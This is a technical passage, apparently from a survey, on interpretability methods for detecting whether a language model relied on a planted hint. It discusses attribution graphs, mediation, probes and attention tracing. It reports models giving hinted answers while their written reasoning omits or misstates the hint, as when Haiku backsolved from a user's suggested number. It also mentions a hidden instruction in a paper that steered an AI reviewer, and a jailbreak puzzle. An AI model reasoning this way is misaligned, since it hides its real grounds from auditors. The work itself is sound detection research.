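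The model therefore appears to rely on the same step heavily or very little, depending on the experiment. The result with ordinary attention frozen is probably the better guide to the original run, because the attention pattern resembles the one the model uses without an intervention. But freezing attention combines a normal pattern with an abnormal number, a state that no real prompt would produce. Kang and colleagues conclude that an intervention may fail to reveal the mechanism of an undisturbed run. For the chemistry note, an investigator could try the swap from B to C with attention free and with attention frozen. If only the frozen version changes the answer, the model may have been using the note and stopped attending to it once the note conflicted with the chemistry.

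Unnatural states can produce false positives too. According to Kang and colleagues, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found that patching part of an internal state can activate a normally dormant pathway, which changes the output even though the model doesn't ordinarily use that part. Some researchers respond by limiting what they conclude from these tools. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) treat knockouts as exploratory evidence and draw no causal conclusions from them.

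### Finding a route and then its content

A more constructive response is to use a knockout to find a route and donors to find out what travels along it. Darade and Thorat (2026) did this in *Represented Is Not Computed*, using small networks trained on one arithmetic task. Given a number, a base and a digit position, the network had to report the digit at that position when the number is written in that base. For 255 in base 16, the last digit is 15. One way to solve this starts by dividing the number by a power of the base and dropping the remainder. A simple classifier could read the result of that division very accurately from the state at the token for the digit position, but this didn't establish that the network passed the result on to the answer.

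Blocking attention from the answer position to that token cut accuracy from 99.8 to 32.1 percent, so the route mattered. But the drop couldn't show what the route carried, and Darade and Thorat point out that blocking may push a network into an unnatural state. So they left the route open and replaced the keys and values the answer position used there with ones from donor prompts. When the donor prompt had a different digit position, the answer changed to the donor's in 99.84 percent of cases. When it had a different number or base, the answer never changed. The route can't have carried the result of the division, which depends on all three inputs. It carried only the digit position, not the richer content at that token.

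The networks had ten layers and a task with exactly three inputs, so each input could be varied alone. A prompt with a leaked answer is messier, but the same approach applies. Once a knockout has found a route from the note to the answer, an investigator can prepare three donor prompts: one with a different letter, one with the same letter in different words, and one in which the note claims to come from someone else. If only patching from the donor with the different letter changes the answer, the route carries the leaked answer itself. If patching from the reworded donor changes it as much, the model may be reacting to an odd line at the top of the prompt. A knockout alone would give the same result in both cases.

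## Tracing a hint through reasoning that omits it

In the blocking and patching examples, the model answers with a letter and writes no reasoning. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between the note and the answer, and each token can attend to the note and to the reasoning written so far. Several groups have traced the influence of planted hints through long reasoning that never mentions the hints.

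### A suggested answer worked backwards

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, can't compute cos(23423) directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it to multiply that cosine by 5. The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. In its reasoning, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4. The real cosine is about 0.76, with the angle in radians.

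To find out where the 0.8 came from, Lindsey and colleagues built an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how parts of a network contributed to one output token. They considered single neurons poor units for the graph because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. So they trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's feed-forward layers using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a number or the need to name a capital city. The second network reuses the attention weights from Haiku's original run, and error terms correct for any remaining difference from Haiku. With the attention weights fixed, the features affect one another linearly, so the researchers could calculate how much each active feature contributed to every later one. They then dropped the small contributions and grouped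 related features by hand.

The graph for the 0.8 shows that Haiku worked backwards from the suggested answer, 4, to a value that would produce it. Features for the "4" in the user's message and for "5" led to features for dividing by 5, then to features for 4/5 = 0.8, and then to features for writing an 8. The 5 came partly from the question and partly from Haiku's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5", so some of the path ran through text the model had just written.

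The graph describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited groups of features in Haiku itself by setting each group to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting "4", "5" or "divide by 5" weakened the features further along the path and moved the response away from 0.8. The change in the response is better evidence than the weakened features, because the procedure guarantees that some of the effects on intermediate features match the graph. A negative multiple does more than switch a feature off, so the size of the change doesn't measure how much the feature contributed to the original run.

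When the researchers changed the number that the user suggested, Haiku consistently wrote reasoning that ended at the new number. On a different problem, which required the square root of 0.64, Haiku reached the correct result whatever answer the user suggested, though with some second-guessing. The graph for that problem showed the model finding the square root of 64.

Changing the hint is enough to show that the answer depended on it. The graph also shows where the hint entered the reasoning. Haiku's written reasoning left out the hint and presented 0.8 as the cosine, when Haiku had obtained the number by dividing the user's answer by 5.

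This result comes from one prompt, which Lindsey and colleagues call somewhat artificial. They report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from the successes. They also had a clear guess about what they would find, so an auditor who doesn't know which passage to suspect has a harder task. If the graph shows no path from a passage, the model may still have used it, because the path could run through the error terms or the contributions the researchers dropped.

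### Why the model attended to the hint

Attribution graphs take the attention weights as given. The graph for the cosine problem shows that the number 4 moved from the user's message into the calculation, but not why any head attended to that message. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to flattering the user or to using hints directed attention there, but their method can't reveal this influence.

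Leaving out the causes of attention can change a conclusion. In another case studied by Lindsey and colleagues, a word puzzle tricked Haiku into starting to explain how to make a bomb, and the model refused only when it began its next sentence. The researchers then set the features that mark a new sentence to zero. Haiku still refused when the attention weights were frozen, but it kept complying when the weights could respond to the change. The features contributed to the refusal mainly by affecting where the model attended, an effect the graph had left out.

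Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. A head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream. If one writes the stream at each position as a sum of features, the head's score for a token before the softmax splits into one term for every pair of features:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; u_a^\top W_{QK}\, u_b + \text{bias and error terms}$$

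Here $f_a(i)$ is the activation of feature $a$ at position $i$, $u_a$ is the feature's direction in the stream, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A large positive term means this pair of features drew the head's attention to the token.

One example from Kamath and colleagues is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. A small set of heads carried the B to the answer position. They attended to option B because a feature meaning "correct answer" was active on its tokens. The heads seemed to have a constant tendency to attend to correct answers, which was stronger when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested the feature's role by weakening it at option B and adding it at a wrong option, which affected the model's choice.

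A leaked note could work through the same mechanism. If the note activates the "correct answer" feature at option B's line, the heads will attend there just as they would if the chemistry had activated it. Explaining the attention only identifies that feature, so the investigator also has to trace what activated it. Kamath and colleagues couldn't complete that step even for the war question, because error terms obscured what had arrived from other tokens.

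Their method also explains attention scores rather than attention weights, and a head may attend to the note because its scores for other tokens fell. Finding the features responsible still requires manual inspection. Their examples don't include the cosine problem, so why Haiku attended to the suggested answer is still unknown. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also addresses the lack of tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token. It looks for simple, interpretable components in the space where queries and keys interact.

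### Direct and indirect effects

An attribution graph covers one output token, but a hint can influence thousands. The hint may affect the answer directly, when the model reads it at the end, or indirectly, by changing the reasoning that leads to the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava separate the direct and indirect effects with causal mediation analysis, a method from Judea Pearl.

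Let $x$ be the prompt without the hint and $x_h$ the prompt with it. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning that the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. The *natural direct effect* adds the hint to the prompt but keeps the reasoning from the run without it:

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

The *natural indirect effect* leaves the hint out of the prompt but swaps in the reasoning that the hint produced:

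$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

Suppose the chemistry model gives B a probability of 0.10 with no note and its ordinary reasoning. Adding the note but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Leaving the note out but using the reasoning it produced gives 0.55, so the indirect effect is 0.45. With both in place the probability is 0.90, so the total effect is 0.80. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.65 because the note and the reasoning it shaped reinforce each other, so the two effects can't be treated as shares of the total.

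Zaman and Srivastava applied this to reasoning that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three of their small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was clearly larger on two of the sets for Gemma-3-4B, while the indirect effect was larger on two for Llama-3-8B. The direct effect usually dominated when the answer was in data tags, and the indirect effect did when black squares marked an option. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a tag gives the model the answer directly, so the reasoning mostly just justifies it, whereas the squares are subtle enough to act through the reasoning. The evidence for the squares is thin, since they changed only 27 to 95 answers for each small model and set of questions.

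The reasoning also worked by lowering the probability of the other options, in some cases more than by raising that of the hinted one. A judge who looks only for arguments in favour of B could miss this.

An indirect effect above zero shows that the transplanted text affected the model's answer, but not that the argument in the text did. Written reasoning sometimes states the answer near the end. If the transplanted text contains "so the answer is B", the model can copy the letter regardless of the reasoning before it.

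In Qwen-3-32B, a larger model trained to reason at length, the tag's indirect effect was by contrast negative on both sets of questions tested when the answer was in data tags. When the reasoning it wrote with the tag in the prompt was placed in a prompt without the tag, the tagged answer was less likely than with the model's ordinary reasoning. The decrease can't have been large where the tagged answer was already unlikely, but its direction suggests that the tag raised the probability of the answer in spite of the reasoning.

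Another of their tests supports this reading. They took runs in which Qwen-3-32B had switched to the tagged answer without acknowledging the tag, replaced the reasoning with three dots, and left the tag in place. None of the 160 answers to yes-or-no questions that require several facts changed, while 36 of the 146 answers to elementary science questions did. For the yes-or-no questions at least, the model could reach the tagged answer without any written reasoning, so a score based only on tracing the tag's influence through that reasoning would have missed nearly all of it.

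To find where hints leave traces inside the model, Zaman and Srivastava also used the *logit lens*, which converts an intermediate vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They applied it to the attention heads' output at each position in reasoning that never used words such as "Stanford" or "professor". Those words were still among the five highest-scoring tokens at some positions, often near the word "answer", after contrasts such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. In Llama-3.2-3B, the traces of the professor hint peaked between layers 20 and 25. This shows that information about the hint reached those positions, but not that it changed the next sentence. The patterns also varied across models and hints. For Gemma-3-4B with data tags, two of the three sets of questions showed none of them.

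### Silence as incompleteness

From these results, Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers often mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. A transformer runs many computations in parallel to produce an answer, and a paragraph of text can include only some of them. Reasoning that leaves out the hint may still describe other steps that contributed to the answer.

They tested this by giving the models more chances to mention the hint. They sampled 128 responses to each question. If $n$ of them switch to the hinted option and $c$ of those acknowledge the hint, the probability that a random draw of $k$ switched responses includes at least one acknowledgement is

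$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. With the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With data tags or black squares, the small models' scores barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the hint shapes the reasoning in every run but surfaces in only some.

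The rise with $k$ is weak evidence that the model was compressing its reasoning, because the formula produces a rise whenever $c$ is above zero. A model that acknowledges the hint at random in 10 percent of its responses would score 0.81 at $k = 16$. The flat curves for tags and squares mean that acknowledgements were very rare, but they would be flat whether the model was compressing its reasoning or omitting the hint for some other reason.

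The judge's errors make the curves even harder to interpret. Zaman and Srivastava had gpt-oss-20b decide whether each response acknowledged the hint, and compared its verdicts with their own labels for 100 responses. The two agreed 80 percent of the time, but the judge's precision was 36 percent and its recall 31 percent. Those rates correspond to the judge finding 5 of 16 real acknowledgements and wrongly flagging 9 other responses. A judge that always answered "not acknowledged" would have matched their labels 84 percent of the time.

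Nine false alarms among 84 silent responses is a rate of 11 percent. If false alarms occurred at random at that rate, 16 silent responses would include at least one about 84 percent of the time, which is close to Gemma's score. The flat curves for the other hints show that false alarms can't have been that common everywhere, but they could still account for much of Gemma's curve. The missed acknowledgements are a separate problem, because they make some open reasoning look silent. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated two of their other tests, including the one with three dots, on reasoning that contained no hint-related words, and got similar results.

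The argument from incompleteness weakens the charge that models conceal their use of hints, because a missing mention can't establish that the model held back something it would otherwise have written. But incompleteness excuses only omissions. It doesn't cover Haiku's claim about the cosine, which was a misstatement, and it is a poor defence of reasoning distorted to fit the hint. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the hinted reasoning treats an electrical path as a physical path that must stay clear of obstacles. In either case, an auditor who reads one run sees an argument for B and no sign of the note, even if the model would have mentioned the note in another of 16 attempts.

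### Many small nudges

Mediation analysis treats the reasoning as one block. Macar and colleagues broke it into sentences to find out where the professor's hint takes effect. For each of their 40 questions, they chose one run that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the first sentence of that run's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

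The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. When the hint was removed, the model tended to continue the biased reasoning without immediately correcting it. Across all runs, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30 percent less often with the hint than without. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly changes many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check, and the changes accumulate.

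Some of the climb would appear without any hint, because the experiment used only runs that ended at the hinted answer. Any reasoning that ends at B tends to make B more likely as more of it is added to the prompt. Repeating the procedure on unhinted runs that happened to end at B would show how much of the climb comes from this selection. The missing "Waits" are better evidence of nudging in this respect, because they come from comparing runs with and without the hint.

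A hint can decide an answer through small effects on many sentences. Suppose the chemistry reasoning has 41 sentences, each of which supports either B or another option, and the model answers B if at least 21 support it. Without the note, each sentence has a 45 percent chance of supporting B, independently of the others, and the model answers B in about 26 percent of runs. If the note raises that chance to 55 percent, the model answers B in about 74 percent of runs. The formula for the probability of necessity then implies that around 65 percent of those B answers depended on the note. Yet any one sentence in favour of B is only 1.2 times as likely with the note as without it, so a judge who examined the sentences one at a time would find nothing suspicious.

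By the time the model writes its answer, it can rely on those 41 sentences instead of the note. Every attention head at the final position may then give the note almost no weight, and blocking attention from that position to the note may change nothing, even though the answer would probably have been different without the note. This is an inference from how the hint's effect builds up, because Macar and colleagues didn't measure attention to the hint.

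Following attention through relay tokens wouldn't solve the problem, because part of the note's influence doesn't travel through attention. When the note changes which word the model writes, that word enters the context with the same starting vector it would have had if the model had written it for another reason. Attention rollout, an attribution graph for the final token, and a knockout that keeps the written reasoning fixed all treat the word as a source in its own right, so they attribute to the sentence an effect that began with the note. To include this route, an investigator has to let the model write the reasoning again, as with removal scores.

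### Attention between sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked which sentences shape the rest of a long piece of reasoning, and whether attention can identify them. They studied 20 solutions to ten hard mathematics problems, generated by a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The solutions averaged 144 sentences each. None of the problems came with a hint, but the methods would apply to problems that did.

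For their reference measure, resampling, they restarted the reasoning 100 times just before a sentence, kept the runs in which the replacement sentence meant something different, and compared the final answers with those from runs that kept the original. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt affected the final answer more than sentences that did a calculation.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was on course to answer 20 until its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first, which led to the correct answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence would not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion. An investigator who tested for a note's influence by forcing an answer early in the reasoning would miss it for the same reason.

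For the attention-based measure, Bogdan and colleagues looked for *receiver heads*, attention heads in which later sentences attend mainly to a few earlier ones. These heads mostly focused on the same sentences, typically plans, doubts and checks. But the attention a sentence received from them correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences under resampling (average rank correlation 0.22). Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that even this correlation may be partly an artefact, because a sentence's position in the reasoning affects how much attention it receives from these heads.

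Switching receiver heads off gave modest evidence that they matter. With all 1,920 heads on, the model solved 64.1 percent of a larger set of problems. Accuracy fell to 27.7 percent with the 512 strongest receiver heads off, compared with 37.3 percent with 512 mostly random heads from the same layers off. With 256 heads off, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

For their last measure, a knockout, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, and recorded how much the model's predictions changed at each later sentence. The results agreed with resampling about as well as the receiver heads had, with an average correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, because the two methods measure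 partly different things and resampling is noisy. But with correlations this low, a large knockout effect is weak evidence of how much any particular sentence mattered.

An investigator could apply the same knockout to the chemistry note and see which sentences of the reasoning change when the model can't attend to it. This would test the nudging idea more directly than either study did. The usual cautions about knockouts apply. Because the expected effects are small, a control with an unrelated line of the same length would matter even more.

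### Probes that read the source from hidden states

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal state. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on reasoning that contained none of the keywords that would reveal a hint. In one example, questions from MMLU came with an expert's suggested answer, and a probe on layer 20 of Qwen-3-8B predicted which option the expert had suggested. It was right 99 percent of the time at the start of the reasoning, little better than chance in the middle, and 95 percent at the end.

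The recovery at the end makes it less clear that the final answer is independent of the note. Only attention could have brought the suggested option back to that position, either directly from the hint or through tokens in between. The probe isn't just predicting the model's answer, since Mirtaheri and Belkin report that such probes remain accurate when the model rejects the hint. But the recovery shows only that the model read the hint. The low point in the middle is equally limited evidence, because a hint can influence which sentence the model writes without its letter being readable at the token the probe examines.

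Their main experiment tested whether a model that gave the hinted answer would have answered differently without the hint. They call the reasoning "motivated" if it would have and "aligned" if not, and they labelled each case by running the model once with the hint and once without. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random motivated case above a random aligned one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning beat GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a narrower one for Llama. Probes applied before the model began writing did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text. In a harder version of the task, which included cases where the model later rejected the hint, these early probes scored between 0.65 and 0.82.

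A probe could succeed at this without detecting any influence from the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin planted a hint for every option of every question, so in the aligned cases the hint happened to name the option the model preferred anyway. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by reading whether the model itself favours the hinted option. It would then be predicting dependence from what the model knows, which could be useful to the examiner but would not show how the model produced its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes rely on and whether those features have any causal role.

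Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether a model took a name from its context or from memory. They tried to build examples in which only one source was available. If a model could supply a name from memory, they deleted that name from a Wikipedia passage and had the model complete a sentence that called for it. If the model couldn't, they left the name in. On new examples, a simple probe at the first token of the completion reached an F1 score of about 0.92 for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so wording explains some, but not most, of the result.

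In these examples, the name a model gave appeared in the context only when it came from there, so a probe might have learned to check whether the answer appears in the prompt. To test this, Brink and colleagues took questions that models could already answer and put the correct answer into an unrelated passage. The simple probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541, close to chance. The simple probe had evidently learned more than text matching, though matching text still misled it fairly often.

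Brink and colleagues' most relevant test used questions that the model could answer from either memory or the passage. The probe classified 87.1 percent of the answers as coming from the passage. They interpret this as a preference for context, but nobody knows the true source of those answers, and a probe that partly responds to the presence of the answer in the prompt would also classify most of them this way. Single-letter answers are even harder to classify, because every option letter is in the prompt whether or not the prompt leaks the answer. The probes also work less well when the answer isn't a clear name.

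When a model is given a leaked answer that it could have reached alone, the two kinds of probe would tend to give opposite results. Mirtaheri and Belkin's training labels count such a case as aligned, and so as free of influence, while Brink and colleagues' probe would probably attribute the answer to the context. The results differ because Mirtaheri and Belkin had labels for whether the answer depended on the hint, while Brink and colleagues had labels for the answer's source, and only in cases where there was no second source. To train a probe for answers that could have come from either source, researchers would need labels from interventions such as swapping the letter along a known path.

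### Where detectors of unfaithful reasoning fail

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested detectors of unfaithful reasoning against human labels on about 1,300 chains of thought from four models. Of the chains labelled unfaithful, 69 percent led to wrong answers. Using only whether the answer was wrong to predict unfaithfulness gave an AUC of about 0.70, which matched or beat every automatic measure they tried.

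Among right answers, the better automatic measures scored between 0.63 and 0.67, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, scored 0.83. Among wrong answers, none of the automatic measures did detectably better than chance, and the judge scored 0.68. Probes found a signal among wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring about 0.67, but not a reliable one in Qwen-2.5-7B. The automatic measures would therefore not help an auditor tell an honest mistake from a wrong answer with a misleading justification.

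One of the measures deletes each step of the reasoning in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability, on the theory that the answer depends on the reasoning if the reasoning is faithful. Its AUC was 0.35, worse than chance, so reasoning that people called unfaithful tended to get the higher score. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has actually solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a justification built around a fixed answer no longer holds without it. Leave-one-out scores for passages have the same weakness.

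The human labels also have limits, because the annotators saw only the text and, according to Angdembay and colleagues, probably knew whether each answer was right. The researchers therefore also built a set of cases with hints. They took problems that a model had got wrong, asked again with the user suggesting the correct answer, and kept the runs in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion. Probes separated these from runs in which the model had solved a problem unaided, with AUCs of 0.75 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen. But probes given only the question scored about 0.65, and a classifier given only the text scored 0.61 for Llama and 0.75 for Qwen, so some of the signal reflects how hard the problems were and how the models wrote about them.

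Llama's hint-trained probes also worked to some extent on the wrong answers that people had labelled, with an average AUC of 0.62. Qwen's did so only when they were trained on logic questions instead of mathematics. Angdembay and colleagues also trained probes on reasoning that models had written under instructions to justify a given answer. Those probes detected other instructed justifications well but did not carry over to the human-labelled cases in either model. Instructed rationalisations are easy to produce, but a detector trained on them may not work on other kinds.

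Angdembay and colleagues gave the models the problems from the hint cases once more, without the hint, and the models solved 59 percent of them. Many of the switches may therefore have been lucky second attempts, and a probe trained on them learns partly from runs in which the hint made no difference.

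## Closed models, newer attention designs and misleading attention

Probes, attribution graphs and knockouts require access to the model's internals, and researchers have mostly tried them on small open models with short prompts. An examiner who suspects a leak in a commercial product rarely has that access. Even a company investigating its own model may find that its software never stored the attention weights, or that most of the model's layers don't compute any.

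### What an outsider can test

Developers of closed models let outsiders send prompts and read replies, but not inspect the weights or the attention. Many also show only a summary of the reasoning, which limited the thirty-model replication of the hint experiments. The full reasoning might mention the note even if the summary doesn't, so the note's absence from a summary is even weaker evidence that the model didn't rely on it than its absence from the full reasoning.

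Removal tests remain possible with a closed model, because they need only prompts and answers. The investigator can delete the note, replace it with a neutral line of the same length, change its letter from B to C, or delete an unrelated line as a control. Measuring the effect is harder if the interface doesn't report probabilities. Leave-one-out and ContextCite use the probability of the original output, so the investigator would have to estimate it by counting answers over repeated runs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in that probability from 90 to 80 percent, they would need about 200 runs with the note and 200 without. Log-odds can reveal a contribution that is hidden when the answer's probability is close to 100 percent, but they are even harder to estimate, because a model that answers B 99.9 percent of the time gives another answer only about once in a thousand runs.

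An investigator can count how often a model gives a particular multiple-choice letter, but a long report will almost never come out word for word the same twice. For a report, the investigator has to choose one recommendation or claim and count how often it appears.

To separate a hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning, the investigator has to paste reasoning from one run into another. If the interface hides the reasoning or doesn't allow this, the investigator can measure only the total effect, which is enough for the examiner. But if the product itself adds the passage, for example in hidden developer instructions, an outsider can't remove it and may not know it exists.

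### Tracing on a substitute model

For closed models, Wang and colleagues propose running AttnTrace on an open model instead. They give Llama-3.1-8B the original prompt and the closed model's answer, then record how much attention Llama gives each passage as it processes the answer. In one test, they planted an instruction three times in each document. The five highest-ranked passages included 92 percent of the planted text when GPT-5 had written the answer, compared with 93 percent when Llama had written it.

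The trace shows which passages Llama attends to when it processes GPT-5's words. At best, it shows what Llama would have used to write them. The two models probably agree on a planted instruction, which attention scores detect easily, but they could easily differ on the chemistry question. If Llama can't solve the chemistry question, the note is its only source for B, and the trace may rank the note first even if GPT-5 worked out the answer without it. The trace could also miss a hint that influenced GPT-5 but was too subtle for a smaller model to pick up.

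Wang and colleagues have better evidence about GPT-5 itself. It gave the planted answer in 60 percent of cases before they removed the five passages that the trace had identified, and in none afterward. This is a removal test on the closed model, since they used the substitute only to choose what to remove. A substitute can save an investigator from testing hundreds of passages one by one. But if it identifies the wrong passage, the removal test will show no effect, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that no passage mattered.

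They also had GPT-4o-mini review an 18,350-word paper containing a hidden instruction to write a positive review, and the review strongly recommended acceptance. The trace on Llama took 36 seconds and gave the top rank to the 100-word segment containing the instruction. The ranking locates a suspicious passage but doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini would have written a harsher review without the instruction. Testing that would require deleting the instruction and asking GPT-4o-mini for several new reviews.

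### Recomputing attention weights

With an open model, an investigator can obtain the attention weights, but usually has to compute them again. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention don't keep them. If $s_{ij}$ is a head's score for token $j$ before the softmax, the head's result at position $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

The program goes through the text in blocks, adds each block's contribution to the sums in the numerator and denominator, and divides at the end. It never needs the full list of weights, so it discards each block's scores after using them.

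Storing all the attention weights for a 30,000-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 920 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Each of the model's 1,024 heads has about 450 million weights, because every token can attend to itself and all earlier ones. The weights from a single answer token take only about 61 megabytes, so an investigator can run the model once over the recorded prompt and answer, and compute the weights only for the positions of interest.

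This works for AttnTrace and AT2, which need only the attention from the model's response. Attention rollout needs the weights at every position, since any token could pass information to later ones. Even averaged over heads, those weights take up about 29 gigabytes for the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues report that plain averaging of attention over a 30,000-token context used 74.8 gigabytes of GPU memory. AttnTrace used 39.9 gigabytes, because it processes only 40 percent of the passages at a time. It typically took 10 to 20 seconds per answer, or about one second for each random selection of passages. Several GPUs could process the selections in parallel.

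Long agent transcripts require more storage and computation. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens with a million tokens of context, the attention weights from those tokens would fill about 20 terabytes in a model with as many heads as Llama. An investigator who needs only the total for each passage can add up the weights during the run and discard them, but still has to compute them all. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result of a tool call stays in an agent's context for the rest of the task, though it typically matters only for the steps that requested it. A leaked note in an early result could therefore influence any later step, including the choice of which file to open next. If the agent's software shortened or summarised earlier results, the investigator also needs the exact context the model had at each step.

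### Layers that don't attend to every token

Ho and colleagues calculate that one Qwen-3.5 model, with a million tokens of context, has to load 15 gigabytes of stored keys and values for every token it writes. To reduce this load, many newer models restrict attention in most of their layers. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counts the designs used in 101 entries in a gallery of language models. Twenty-seven combine layers that attend only to nearby text with layers that attend to all of it, and 15 combine attention with linear layers, which keep a running summary of the text. Six use DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which each position attends to a small selection of earlier tokens. Some models belong to more than one group.

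**Sliding windows.** In a sliding-window layer, each position can attend only to the most recent tokens, so a note outside the window gets zero weight. Positions in between can still relay its content forward, by up to one window length per layer. With a window of 1,000 tokens, 20 such layers could carry it about 20,000 tokens, but the practical reach seems to be much shorter. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a model with sliding windows in every layer, describes rebuilding the window layers' stored state from only the last window of text, although an exact calculation requires much more. This barely affected performance. However, almost all of that model's layers also have attention that covers the whole context, which gives a distant note another route.

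**Sparse attention.** Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in November 2026. The model uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in 24 of its 93 layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, a small component called an indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, and the layer attends only to those. A token that the indexer doesn't select gets no weight at that step, but the indexer can select it at the next one.

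These weights are exactly zero, and unlike the zeros in a knockout, they occur in the original run. The indexer does score the note, but if the note isn't among the 2,048 highest-scoring positions, the indexer would have selected the same positions without it. The zeros are informative only for long prompts. If the chemistry prompt has 300 tokens, the indexer selects all of them, so the note's selection isn't evidence of whether the model used it.

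**Compressed entries.** Some models merge neighbouring tokens before attending to them. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a layer compresses the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry and then attends to a selection of those entries. If the letter B from the note shares an entry with the first words of the question, the attention weight on that entry can't show which of the two the model was retrieving.

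In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, some layers reuse the selection made by an earlier layer, so if the note is missing from five layers, that may reflect a single selection. In the upper half of the network, the stored entries for the whole context come from the output of layer 20, so an attention weight on the note's entry there is a weight on a vector that already contains information from earlier text.

**Linear attention.** The other 69 layers of Kimi K3.1 Pro use Kimi Delta Attention, which gives no weights to individual tokens. It keeps a table of numbers of fixed size, called the state, and updates it with each new token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model with such layers, describes the update. The layer lets old content decay, looks up what the state holds for the new token's key, compares this with the new value and writes the difference:

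$$S_t = \bar{S}_t + \beta_t\, k_t\left(v_t - \bar{S}_t^{\top} k_t\right)^{\top}, \qquad \bar{S}_t = D_t S_{t-1}$$

Here $S_t$ is the state after token $t$, $D_t$ sets how much of each row the layer keeps, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly it writes. A later position reads the state by multiplying the state by that position's query. If a later token has the same key as the note and the layer writes at full strength, that token's value replaces the note's.

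An investigator could follow these updates and calculate how much of the note's value vector remains in a later result. But the coefficient can be negative, the coefficients for all tokens don't sum to 1, and each depends on later tokens' updates, so they can't be read as shares of attention or used that way in rollout.

Attention maps therefore cover only a minority of the layers in these models. Raschka's *hybrid attention* gives the ratio of linear to attention layers as three to one for Qwen3.5 and seven to one for Ling 2.5. The linear layers' state can also carry the note's content to the answer, much as the recurrent encoders did in the text classifiers of 2019. A knockout that blocks only the attention layers does not prevent this. The investigator would also have to stop the linear layers from writing the note's tokens into the state.

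### When exclusion rules out reading

Suppose a model has only windowed and sparse layers, without compression, and a log shows that no position in the reasoning or the answer could attend to the note in any layer. This would be strong evidence that the model didn't read the note directly while writing. But the end of the question might have attended to the note when the model first processed the prompt, and later positions might have picked up the note's content from there. To rule out such indirect routes, the log would have to cover every position after the note. If none of them attended to it in any layer, its content couldn't have reached the answer.

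Ho and colleagues built a system that creates part of such a log. It divides a long document into segments of about 2,000 tokens, and the model writes tags naming the segments it needs. The software then blocks the other segments in the layers that attend to the whole context. With this system, Gemma-4-31B attended to 49 percent of the earlier tokens, and its average accuracy fell only from 86.5 to 85.1 percent.

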